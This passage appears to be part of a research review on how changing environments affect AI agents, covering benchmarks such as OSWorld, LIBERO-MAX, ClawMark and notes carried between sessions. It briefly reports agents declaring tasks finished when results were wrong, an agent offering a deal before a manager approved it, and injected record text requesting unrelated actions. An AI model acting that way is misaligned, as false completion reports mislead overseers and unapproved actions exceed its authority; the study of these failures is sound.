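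The experiment covered 100 tasks from OSWorld and 49 from DynaCU-Bench, each run three times. DynaCU-Bench is a collection of web pages that change on their own, including live dashboards, rotating banners, short-lived notifications and simple games.

| Agent | OSWorld, alone | OSWorld, with NightWatch | DynaCU-Bench, alone | DynaCU-Bench, with NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model (MiMo-V2.6-Flash) | 66.3% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 44.2% |
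| Smaller model (Qwen3.8-27B) | 56.3% | 58.7% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

On OSWorld, the differences were well within the variation between repeated runs. Yet when the larger model worked alone, the screen changed between the screenshot and the action on 17.4% of steps. NightWatch cut this to 8.3% without a clear effect on success.

Most of these changes were probably harmless. The 17.4% includes any significant change anywhere on the screen, apart from a few exclusions such as the clock. When Su and colleagues counted only changes around the spot where the agent was about to act, they found them in 1.2% of such actions. On 9.6% of steps, more than half of the 17.4%, the screen was already changing when the agent took its screenshot and kept changing before the agent acted. The most likely cause of these changes is the agent's own previous action, such as opening a page that was still loading, rather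 than drift.

The OSWorld result is only weak evidence that harmful changes have no effect, because NightWatch prevented so few of them. It reduced actions on a changed target only from 1.2% to 0.8%, and it cancelled about three actions per hundred tasks. Its main benefit there was speed. It ended unnecessary waits, which cut the larger agent's non-reasoning time from 197 to 133 seconds per task.

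On DynaCU-Bench, the larger agent's gain of 4.7 points is seven more successes in 147 runs. When Su and colleagues repeated the ordinary agent's fixed two-second wait within their own control software, it scored 33.3%, nine fewer successes than before, so two versions of the same baseline differ by more than the reported improvement. The smaller agent didn't improve. NightWatch may well help on changing pages, but these runs don't show by how much.

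PUSV, a cruder safeguard, compares the screen before and after the agent thinks, and cancels a click if enough pixels have changed. On DynaCU-Bench, it did worse than the unassisted agent with both models, scoring 33.3% with the larger and 32.0% with the smaller. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless dashboard refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents had a similar problem in Tileworld, where they lost time reconsidering plans that were still good.

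Timing may matter more on DynaCU-Bench than the small gain suggests. The gain reflects only the failures that NightWatch can prevent, and NightWatch doesn't make the agent think faster. With the larger model, 21 of the 49 tasks failed in every run, with or without NightWatch. In 53 of the 63 NightWatch runs on these tasks, the agent reached the time limit. It needed 9.1 seconds of generation per step, and notifications and games often changed sooner than that. Su and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a faster agent. That is plausible, but only a run with the pages paused could show how many of the 21 tasks failed because the agent was too slow.

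On OSWorld, by contrast, timing doesn't explain the failures on the hardest tasks. Eleven tasks failed in every run, and in 27 of the ordinary agent's 33 attempts at them, it declared the task finished when the result was wrong.

### Is most computer work static anyway?

Schneider and colleagues write that the environment in coding and most computer use is "naturally static without interaction", and they use this to explain why training in static environments works well for such tasks. If they are right, the collapse in performance under time pressure in games is weak evidence of how agents will perform when they write software or fill in forms.

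The OSWorld figures largely support them. The target had changed in only 1.2% of targeted actions, so an agent can usually think for sixteen seconds and still find its button in the same place. Code in a private working copy is probably even more stable, since it normally changes only when the agent edits it.

Schneider and colleagues don't measure how static real work is, and the usual benchmarks can't show this either. The report on *ARE* points out that SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and τ-bench, which tests customer service, pause the environment while the agent works, so their environments are static by design. Chen and Wang list nine other benchmarks, including OSWorld, in which the applications keep running while the agent thinks, but none of the nine distinguishes timing failures from other failures. An OSWorld task also gives the agent a computer to itself, whereas in an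 office other people edit the same documents and answer the same emails.

Outside changes that ruin too few short runs to be detected could still ruin many long ones. The larger agent in the NightWatch study took an average of 11 minutes per OSWorld task. If outside changes ruined 1% of such runs, Su and colleagues couldn't have detected this with only 300 runs and a spread of several points between repetitions. At the same constant rate, outside changes would ruin about 35% of eight-hour runs.

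## Experiments that change the world partway through a task

Harmful outside changes are rare in short benchmark runs, so experimenters who want to measure their effects have to introduce them. These experiments estimate the failure model's 1 − *r*, the chance that an agent doesn't recover from a change, but not *L*, the rate at which changes occur.

### One change, early or mid-motion

Pakdamansavoji changed a simulated world while a robot arm carried out five instructions in a row. Each case changes one thing during one instruction and compares three runs: one without the change, one with the change in place when the instruction begins (early), and one where the change happens while the arm is moving (mid-motion).

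Averaged over ten robot policies and eight kinds of change, the total effect split as follows, in percentage points of success:

total effect (−6.9) = cost of the changed world (−9.3) + effect of timing (+2.4)

Encountering the change mid-motion offset part of the loss, but every policy's success rate still fell overall, by 4.4 to 9.9 points. These averages understate the harm of a single change, because the change took place in only 45 to 81% of cases, depending on the policy. In the rest, the robot had usually failed already or the change couldn't be applied, and those cases were counted as no loss.

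Whether timing mattered depended on what changed. In this table, a positive number means that the robots did better when the change came mid-motion.

| What changed | Effect of timing, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot sees (camera, image noise, lighting, textures, distracting objects) | +5.4 | +4.3 to +6.4 |
| The physical scene or the robot itself | −0.6 | −2.2 to +0.9 |
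| The instruction | −9.4 | −16.4 to −3.6 |

Perceptual changes reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion. Timing had no detectable effect for physical changes, though the interval does not rule out an extra loss of about two points. Revised instructions were the only kind of change for which having started under the old conditions clearly hurt performance, but that result comes from a smaller, exploratory set of 230 cases.

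To find out why a late perceptual change did less harm, Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the changed view in place. Every policy then did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse than in the ordinary mid-motion run. A late change probably does less harm because a robot halfway to its target has less of the task left to complete with the changed view.

Old plans also helped. One policy, X-VLA, plans 30 movements at a time and carries out 20 before it looks again. When Pakdamansavoji discarded its queued movements at the moment of the change, it lost 4.7 points. The queued movements came from a clean image, and the target hadn't moved, so they were still right. A new plan based on the noisy image was worse. (Differences of this size are close to what training the same policy again can produce.)

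When a block did move, outdated plans explained only a minority of the failures. The arm turned toward the block's new position within a few steps in both failed and successful runs, and it passed through the old position in only 27 of 150 failures. In most of the failed runs, the robot seems to have responded to the change and then failed to finish the job.

The harm also lasted beyond the affected instruction. Even when a policy completed that instruction both with and without the change, its success rate on the next one was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points lower after the change. Timing again made little difference. When all three runs completed the affected instruction, success on the next one was 85.5% in the unchanged run, 78.0% after an early change and 77.5% after a mid-motion change. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of failure were 1.67 times higher on each later instruction.

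This matters for long tasks because the failure model treats an agent that has recovered from a change as if it were as reliable as before. If a lasting change instead raises the error rate for the rest of the run, several such changes could make the hazard rise over the run. No case in *CALVIN-MAX* contains more than one change, so this remains a guess. The effect may be smaller in language model agents, because an agent that has found a renamed folder can write down the new name, whereas the simulation resets each robot policy's memory at every instruction.

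### Why two runs can't separate the causes

Two months earlier, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had shown in *LIBERO-MAX* that one change during a task lowers the success rate of every robot policy they tested. They ran fourteen policies on 8,000 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair use the same actions until the gripper comes near its target, when the scene changes in one of them. The change lowered success rates by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and each policy failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it had solved without the change.

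Sharing the earlier actions removes differences that arose before the change. After the change, one run continues in a different world, and its robot has also had to deal with the change partway through the task. A fall of 20 points could mean either that the robot can't cope with a change during its work or that it was never able to work in the new conditions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this for one kind of change, a shifted camera, by adding runs with the camera in its new position from the start.

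| Policy | Original camera | Shifted from the beginning | Shifted mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

The middle column shows that X-VLA can hardly work from the new viewpoint at all, and that starting from the old one helped a little. Without that column, X-VLA would look like a policy that adapts terribly. This test doesn't isolate timing either. Moving the camera before the first action alters everything the robot does afterwards, so the two changed runs no longer share a history. The split is cleaner in Pakdamansavoji's test because the early change comes after the same earlier instructions and from the same robot position. That test also covers many more kinds of change.

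Average scores can hide failures caused by the timing of a change. HiMem-WAM scored nearly the same with the original camera position as when the camera moved mid-task, but the move made it fail 66 cases it had passed and pass 67 it had failed. Across the three policies, the robot succeeded with the camera in either position throughout but failed when it moved midway in 84 of 3,000 cases. In all 84, the policy received a new image after the move, and in 13 it carried out no movements left over from before the move, so acting on an old plan can't explain those 13.

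Taking images more often did not close the gap either. Zhang and colleagues varied how many movements four policies made between images, and in all 18 settings the success rate in changed runs was 11.1 to 23.0 points below the rate in unchanged runs. X-VLA succeeded in 10.8% of changed runs when it took an image after every two movements and in 39.2% when it took one after every sixteen. It also did better in unchanged runs when it took images less often, so the improvement probably reflects the interval that suits the policy rather than a benefit from ignoring change.

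On 300 cases with sudden image noise, a program that repaired bad images before they reached X-VLA raised success from 40.7% to 47.7%, while success without the noise barely changed. Repairing every image worked about as well as repairing only those that looked corrupted, so part of the loss could be recovered without detecting that anything had changed.

These robot policies turn images and a short instruction into arm movements and don't write plans or notes, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often an office agent would fail. The results do show that researchers can't attribute a drop in performance after a change to outdated information unless they also run the task with the new conditions present from the start.

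### Breaking an assumption the agent relied on

Singh and colleagues studied language model agents that work through a command line. Their method starts from a task that GPT-5.5 has solved. A model reads the successful attempts and lists the assumptions they relied on, such as a writable directory or a particular version of a tool. The pipeline then makes one of those assumptions false without changing the instruction or the test of success. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, a revised solution works, and GPT-5.5 can still succeed without being told about the change.

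Seven models attempted three sets of tasks. On the easiest set, their average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

Performance on the original tasks only roughly predicted performance on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 before the change but 13 points lower after it.

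When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what was different, the agents recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost success (59.2% to 82.1% across models). Most of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what had changed, not in coping with it. The average may slightly overstate the benefit of knowing what changed, since an agent told from the start also avoids wasting steps on a plan that can't work.

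The agents usually did run into evidence of the change. A grader based on GPT-5.5 judged that GPT-5.5 recognised it in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 went on to identify the cause in 78.5% of runs and revise its approach in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3% and 47.1%. Weaker agents more often repeated a command that had already failed and then gave up. (A grader built on one of the two models under comparison isn't ideal.)

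More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. In an environment that keeps changing while the model reasons, the extra time could cancel the gain.

The training results are the best evidence that handling an altered environment is partly a separate skill. When Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary tasks, its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. Training on ordinary tasks can therefore widen the gap between an agent's scores in familiar and altered environments. When half of the training tasks were altered versions, the model did about as well on the original test tasks (56.2%) and much better on the altered ones (27.6%).

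Because the change is in place from the start, Pakdamansavoji would attribute the loss to the changed world and none of it to timing. The size of the loss also depends on which changes were selected. Singh and colleagues kept only those that make a known solution fail, and most changes on a real computer don't.

### New goals and interruptions

A change can also come from the user. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, gave language models control of one to three simulated robots, at the level of commands such as "take" and "put". They wrote 99 tasks and made up to five versions of each:

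- Clean: nothing unexpected happens.
- Updated: the user changes an assignment, a rule or a preference after work has begun.
- Interrupted: the agent has to suspend a goal, do something else and return to it.
- Faulty: grasps and placements can fail, and the robot's detectors can miss objects.
- Combined: several of these happen in one run.

A grasp that sometimes fails is a random fault, not drift, so only the updated and interrupted versions contain drift on their own. In both, the user announces the change, so the agent doesn't have to discover it, but it does have to remember what it was doing and which of its earlier commitments still hold.

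Finishing suspended work turned out to be hard. In tasks with several robots, GPT-6.1 Sol finished it in 12 of 21 cases, and a small Qwen model trained for these tasks finished it in none of 12. The models also differed in which disruptions they handled best. Of the tasks it completed without disruptions, Gemini Robotics ER 2 still completed more when robot skills failed at random than when the user interrupted. Across the models, more than 60% of failures ended with the agent reporting back when it should have acted, or making no further progress. Bernat and colleagues interpret these endings as signs that agents had dropped unfinished work.

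The faults are fixed in advance, but each occurs only if the agent reaches a certain stage of the task, so a weak agent that fails early meets fewer of them. Comparing models by the share of their fault-free successes that they keep when faults are added is therefore a little unfair to strong agents, which complete more long tasks and so have more successes to lose.

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on travel planning tasks that they must complete using the cheapest series of tools. During a run, a tool can become unavailable, the user's preferences can change, or tool prices can change without an announcement. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 found the cheapest series less than 75% of the time when prices were fixed and about 35% of the time when they changed. An agent that spends slightly more than necessary on tools is marked wrong, although most users would be satisfied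 with the result, so the drop overstates how often a price change makes the agent fail outright.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on each task twice, once with a change of request partway through and once without. Tasks that failed without the interruption and succeeded with it were more common than the reverse. Apart from tasks that failed both times, they were the largest group, with 70 for Claude Opus. The new message may have helped by drawing attention to a requirement, but agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the difference may be luck. Because of this variation, a pair of runs can't show that the interruption caused a particular failure. The robot experiments avoid much of this problem by replaying identical actions up to the change.

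### Difficult surroundings

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) reports the largest drop in success rate in this group of experiments. In its test, BACKDROP, sixteen models worked on 618 tasks in simulated apps, including email and payments. Each task has a clean version and a version with up to four hazards, with the same instruction and correct end state in both. Average success fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all the hazards present.

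| Hazard | Share of clean-world successes lost to it alone |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task | 42.2% |
| A tool reports an error without showing whether the action went through | 21.8% |
| The agent comes across a request to change something in an app outside the task | 19.3% |
| Text in a record asks for an unrelated action | 9.7% |

The fall of 38.2 points comes from difficult surroundings, not drift, though Lia and Roy Dipta describe the experiment as a test of whether ability survives a changing world. Three of the four hazards are there before the agent starts, and they don't make anything it has read go out of date. The fourth, a tool error, happens during the run, but it is a fault in the agent's own action.

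It is still relevant because it shows how far success can fall when neither drift nor a longer task is the cause. Someone who compares an agent's score on a tidy benchmark with its record in a real office, and attributes the difference to changes in the office, would wrongly count this entire drop as drift.

The losses from the individual hazards add up to 67.3 points, more than the 38.2 points lost when all the hazards were present, so many tasks must have been vulnerable to more than one hazard. Protecting agents against one hazard would therefore save fewer tasks than the loss listed in its row. For the same reason, removing drift would save fewer runs than the number of drift-related failures.

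The five agents with the highest scores in the clean world lost the most, falling from 92.9% to 46.3%. They had more successes to lose, but they also encountered more of the hazards, probably because they read more of the surrounding records. Advising agents to look around more often therefore has a drawback when some of what they find is misleading.

The tool error is the most relevant to drift because it leaves the agent unsure of the present state. The sensible response is to check whether the action went through before trying again. Agents mishandled the error in up to half of the runs that contained only this error, nearly always by repeating the action. They had a clear sign that something was wrong, so a lack of warning can't explain these failures.

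### When agents ignore what they see

If agents ignore new evidence even when their environment doesn't change on its own, drift might only trigger failures whose real cause is poor updating. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where only the agent's actions change anything. In their example, an agent sees a knife on the table and then decides that it still needs to find one.

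They collected 100 cases like this and measured what the agent believed at each point by adding a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box. The measure starts from the scores that the model gives to the two possible answers:

belief = (score for yes − score for no, with the history) − (the same difference, without the history)

Subtracting the second part removes any general preference for one answer. If the true answer is "no", the sign flips, so that a positive number always means a correct belief. Suppose the key is in the box, so the true answer is "yes", and "yes" scores 1.0 higher than "no" with the history and 1.5 higher without it. The belief is then −0.5, which means the history has pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

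Before the relevant action, the agents had no strong belief either way. After choosing the action but before seeing its result, they formed a strong and wrong one. Seeing the result corrected this belief slightly, but it was still wrong. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a correct description of the world to the agents' histories, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded markedly more often on the same cases.

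The researchers then had agents predict the result of each action, compare it with what they saw, and write down a revised belief. This raised success by an average of 10.4 points for small models trained to do it and 3.3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, which was only given instructions. The gains were larger on harder tasks. Wang, Leong and colleagues credit the training for the difference, but the trained models were also much smaller and may have had more room to improve.

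All 100 cases came from runs in which the agent had already ignored an observation, so they can show what happens when an agent does this but not how often it happens. Both kinds of agent studied were also trained on this household. Still, Grok-4.20 seems to have behaved similarly in the command-line tasks, where it recognised the change in most runs but revised its approach in fewer than half.

So poor updating exists without drift, and it explains part of the harm that drift does. Drift still matters because it can make an agent's correct beliefs false while the agent does everything right, whereas in an unchanging world an agent gets false beliefs only through its own mistakes. When the world changes, an agent with belief inertia therefore has more false beliefs to correct and fails more often, even though its ability to update is the same. These failures need both drift and poor updating,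 as in the earlier case of the old database layout.

Better updating also has limits. In *RoboThink* (2026), a language model monitors a robot policy and issues corrections for a constant error in its movements. When that error reversed partway through a run, the model detected the change one call late, and 51% of runs succeeded. After a sentence was added to its instructions saying that the error might change, the model reported the reversal at its first opportunity. When there was no error to correct, the warning lowered success only slightly, from 91% to 89%. But under the scene changes from LIBERO-MAX, success stayed at 20%. The researchers explain that the language model can't give the robot a skill it lacks.

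Telling the language model agents about the change recovered most of the performance they had lost in the command-line tasks. The robots more often had trouble working out what to do next. How much of the damage from drift comes from poor updating seems to depend on how hard the new conditions are to handle once the agent understands them.

### Task length and the rate of change together

To find out whether drift explains why long tasks fail more, an experimenter would vary task length and the rate of outside change independently and compare every combination. No published experiment appears to do this, though a few come close.

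Bernat and colleagues used tasks that require 10 to 90 successful robot skills, each with clean and changed versions. Across all versions, their trained Qwen model succeeded in 72.7% of tasks in the shortest group and 21.9% in the longest. In clean runs alone, the share of completed subgoals was 1.5 to 30.1 points lower on long tasks than on short tasks of the same type, depending on the model, so length hurts performance even without disturbances. They report the harm from disturbances but don't break it down by task length, and they don't vary how often disturbances occur.

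*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid puzzle to vary environment drift and task complexity separately. The agent sees only a small window of the grid and has to collect three keys and reach a door. The rules for moving and using energy can shift every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to another square every 50 steps. Hazards also spread on their own. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 48% on the smallest grid to 40% on the middle one and 26% on the largest. Gemini 3 Pro's went from 50% to 28%, then 38%. With 50 games per grid size, differences of ten points could easily be chance.

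Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that larger grids do more harm because longer games expose the agent to more shifts. GPT-5.2's successful games averaged 35 steps on the smallest grid, enough for one shift, and 85 on the largest, enough for three shifts and a jump to another square. But a larger grid is also harder to search, so the games would take longer even if nothing changed. Comparing grid sizes therefore still confounds environment drift with task complexity, even in a controlled experiment.

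Separate tests used one disturbance at a time and varied its strength. Some disturbances seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the puzzle moved it every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps showed it new parts of the grid. But each setting had only five games, so one lucky game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. These tests all used the same grid size.

*From Failures to Supervision* (2026) reports how a robot planner handled disturbances in tasks of different lengths. After training, the planner completed 10 of 13 short tasks, up from 7, and 6 of 8 longer ones, up from none. It also usually recovered at its next decision. The study found that recovery didn't take sharply more effort as tasks got longer. But only four tasks were of the longest length, those needed just nine actions, and the results by length don't separate disturbed runs from undisturbed ones.

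The command-line tasks provide limited evidence about the effect of task difficulty, though not of task length. Altering the environment reduced successes by 37% on the easiest set, 41% on the middle set and 29% on the hardest. If harder tasks made agents much worse at handling a change, the reduction should have grown with difficulty. However, the three sets contain different tasks and different alterations, and Singh and colleagues warn that their results don't establish how agents adapt in very long tasks or to several changes.

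The failure model predicts the results of a proper test if length and drift caused failures separately. These invented numbers assume the earlier error rate of 0.005 per step. For the changing world, they also assume one relevant change every ten hours and a 50% chance of recovering from each.

| Task | World stands still | World changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, 5 hours | 78% | 61% |
| 100 steps, 10 hours | 61% | 37% |

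Drift lowers the success rate by 17 percentage points on the short task and 24 on the long one, but in both rows the logarithm of success falls by 0.05 per hour of exposure. Suppose the long task also makes recovery harder, for instance because the agent has more old notes to correct, and the chance of recovery drops from 50% to 25%. Success on the long task with drift (bottom right) would then be 29% instead of 37%. To distinguish these two cases with any confidence, an experimenter would need several hundred runs of the long task and would have to introduce changes according to elapsed time rather than at chosen points in the agent's progress.

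Pakdamansavoji found that a lasting change keeps raising the odds of failure, which is a reason to expect the lower figure. The planner recovered about as quickly in longer tasks as in shorter ones, but that is only weak evidence for the higher figure.

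## Experiments with changes between sessions: memory, rules and tools

An agent that works on a project over several days starts each morning with what it saved the day before: notes on where things are, rules it has worked out, and descriptions of its tools. Any of these may have gone out of date overnight. The outcome depends on whether the agent checks them before relying on them, not on how fast it thinks, because no action was pending when it stopped.

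When an agent works in separate sessions, its exposure to change is also no longer proportional to its working time. Suppose an agent works for one hour a day on five consecutive days. It works for five hours in total, but the project spans 97 hours. At the failure model's invented rate of one relevant change every ten hours, about half a change would occur while the agent works and about nine while it is away. Those nine changes count as environment drift if the whole project is one task, but as changes between tasks if each day brings a new task.

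### Office work over several days

*ClawMark* (2026) tests the first of these cases. Each of its 100 tasks lasts two to six simulated days in an office with files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and spreadsheets. The agent receives a message each morning and works until it has finished for the day. The test software then changes the office overnight. The next morning's message lists some of these changes ("loud events") and omits others ("silent mutations"). In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for a fire. One morning, the table of rates contains new figures and the access log has a new entry, but the message mentions neither.

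Small programs check the state of the office after each day, with 1,537 checks in all. An agent's score is the weighted share of checks it passes, and it solves a task only if it passes every check for that task. Seven models attempted each task once, all with the same scaffold. The daily scores come from the 73 tasks that last exactly three days.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved | Day 1 | Day 2 |
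|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8 | 14% | 83.1 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 20% | 80.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 9% | 76.6 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.4 | 7% | 75.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 8% | 68.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57.2 | 5% | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.0 | 0% | 57.2 | 51.2 |

Six of the seven models did worse on the second day, when outside changes were first introduced. The developers treat the drop as a sign that agents adapt poorly. That may be right, but the second day's work is also different, and harder work could also lower scores. The developers compared the second day only with the first, not with a second day without those changes.

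The main results don't score announced and silent changes separately, so the closest comparison is by type of check. Agents failed 56.5% of the 315 checks for silent changes, compared with 31.6% of all checks. But they also failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they had entered their results in the right service, a mistake they can make even when nothing changes. Checks for silent changes account for only 5.2% of all failures. That figure doesn't measure the total share caused by drift, because two thirds of the failures are on checks written for a single task, and some of those probably depend on changes too.

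Kinds of work where a larger share of the changes were silent weren't noticeably harder. Silent changes made up 67% of the changes in insurance tasks and 59% in clinical ones, yet the seven models' average scores were 76 and 82, above their overall average of 67. Human resources and journalism had the smallest shares, around 30%, and the models averaged 73 and 75. The jobs differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

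These checks can't distinguish an agent that didn't notice a change from one that noticed it but didn't adjust. They cover only the state of the office at the end of the day, which is the same whether the agent never opened the table of rates or read the new figures and used the old ones.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated organisation for a single working day, with language models playing its colleagues. Each turn of the agent's model takes 30 simulated seconds, however long the model really needs, whereas Gaia2 counts the model's actual thinking time. Because the time per turn is fixed in *CoworkerBench*, a slow model misses a deadline only if it uses too many turns or does things in the wrong order. This also removes the trade-off between care and speed that hurt GPT-5 in Gaia2. In *CoworkerBench*, more reasoning reduced failures to take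 a required action by 30% and failures to hold back by 10%, and the extra reasoning took no simulated time.

The fixed charge doesn't help to separate steps from time, though, because turns and simulated time rise together.

Much of the unreliability that Barres and colleagues found has little to do with drift. The best agent, Astra 6.2, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three, so about a third of the tasks had mixed results. In two of the three runs of one such task, the agent offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. The agent had the information it needed from the start, in a contract in its files. Events followed the same script in all three runs, so the difference came from the agent and from its coworkers, who improvise most of their replies.

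### Notes carried from task to task

In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the second case, in which each session brings a new task. They built 18 simulated applications, including a file system, a cinema booking service and a clinical records system, and wrote a series of 16, 24 or 32 tasks for each. One to three times in a series, something changes without notice. For example, a delivery folder might get a new identifier while the rules for delivering to it stay the same. There are 26 such changes in all.

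Each of 20 models went through every series twice, once keeping its notes and once with its notes wiped after each task. Looking things up uses part of a limited budget, so an agent can't rediscover everything each time.

| Model | Average without notes | Average with notes | With notes, first task after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
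| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 |

Each change hurt the agents' performance considerably, but partly outdated notes still seem to have been better than none, probably because most of the notes were still correct after the change. The comparison with having no notes is rough, because those averages cover all tasks and not just the affected ones.

The advantage of having notes recovered faster after some kinds of change than others. When the location or identifier of something changed, the advantage fell by 36 points and was back to its old level by the fourth affected task. When the tools that could complete an operation changed, it fell by about the same amount but was still 8.7 points below its old level at that point. The two groups contain different applications, which may explain part of the difference.

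Huang and colleagues studied how agents revise their notes by following 487 cases in which the notes had been right before the change. The agents were slow to replace outdated facts but rarely lost correct ones. Their notes contained 21% of the new facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Throughout, the notes contained 88% to 91% of the facts that were still true.

The agents may have been slow because they hadn't looked, or because they had looked but hadn't written down what they saw. In the file system, the researchers could check when the new folder identifiers had appeared in an agent's results. The table tracks 122 outdated facts in the 20 models' notes.

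| After affected task | Note now correct | New value seen, note never corrected | Corrected, then wrong again | No sign that the agent had looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 8 | 0 | 101 |
| Second | 59 | 9 | 0 | 54 |
| Third | 91 | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Fourth | 92 | 12 | 14 | 4 |

At first, nearly all the wrong notes were ones the agents hadn't checked, perhaps partly because the task didn't require them. By the fourth task, the agents had seen the new value for 26 of the 30 notes that were still wrong. So, at least in this one application, notes were wrong early on mainly because the agents hadn't noticed the changes, and later mainly because they hadn't revised the notes.

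Some of the revisions failed. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the new identifiers in its memory but left the old ones in a separate rules file. Qwen3.8-Max recorded the new identifiers but dropped them two tasks later.

An agent can notice a change before it corrects its notes. When its saved folder identifier stopped working, GPT-5.5 added a warning to its notes but didn't record the new identifier until two tasks later. It then used the corrected note for five more deliveries without checking it again.

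Checking can also do harm. In one task in the clinical records system, the agent had 17 units to make four corrections. Each correction used two units and each lookup used five. Nothing had changed yet, and all four models compared had the right information in their notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes and made all four corrections. GPT-5.4, which had earlier written itself a warning not to "assume retained handles stay active", made three lookups and had only enough units left for one correction. This is a single case, but it shows the same trade-off between bold and cautious agents as the Tileworld experiments.

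### Hidden rules that change

*AdaExploreBench* includes matched runs in which nothing changes, which the office and notes experiments lack. Its changes occur within a session, but the knowledge that the agent has built up over many cases goes out of date, much as a saved rule would.

In each case, the agent sees numbers describing a situation, for example in finance or health care, and chooses one of four actions. A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can try invented cases beforehand to learn the rule. Partway through, a new factor replaces one of the factors in the rule, and another factor starts to count in the opposite direction. Nobody tells the agent about the change, but its results get worse. The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones.

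Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score of the eight models by 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, and GPT-6 Sol hardly gained. The weakest models gained less than one point because they had learned too little for a rule change to lower their scores much.

That average does not show the sharp loss just after the change. In the six models that had learned something, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the next batch of cases, and by the end it was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

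Part of this loss comes from having to learn a second rule, rather than from outdated beliefs. Even an agent told immediately that the first rule no longer held would need time to learn the second. The theory of regret under changing rules also counts the loss from that learning. A third set of runs, in which the agent is told about the change, would show how much of the loss comes from not knowing about it.

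Agents often assessed the rule identically before and after the change, either because they hadn't checked or because they hadn't understood what they saw. The number of earlier trials they repeated after the change suggests that both happen:

| Model | Earlier trials repeated after the change | Score for identifying what changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7.0 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3 | 64 |
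| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16.0 | 45 |

GPT-6 Luna hardly looked, and DeepSeek looked more than any other model but understood less of what it saw than Gemini did. Making all the agents run more trials raised the number of different trials per episode from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by two points. The researchers suspect that the agents chose uninformative trials, though they didn't measure this directly.

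Agents were also worse at revising a belief than at adding one. In 17.7% of episodes, they identified the factors removed from and added to the rule but missed the factor whose effect had changed direction. The reverse happened in only 4.1%.

### Harm from the outdated notes themselves

An agent with outdated notes may do badly because it lacks the new information, because the notes mislead it, or because any long text in its context distracts it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, separated these possibilities. In their experiment, one agent passes its notes to another, which also receives all the original evidence. For example, the second agent might have to find the category with the highest spending in a list of purchases. In an early note, the top category is groceries, which was correct until more restaurant bills came in. The second agent can always work out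 the right answer from the list, so it never lacks information.

To test for distraction, they gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B one correct note plus a large, roughly constant amount of other text. The table compares its accuracy in these runs with its accuracy when it had only the original evidence.

| Text added to the correct note | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 32 copies of an outdated note | −15 |
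| 32 outdated notes in varied wording | −11 |
| Neutral text | +33 |
| 32 copies of a correct note | +36 |

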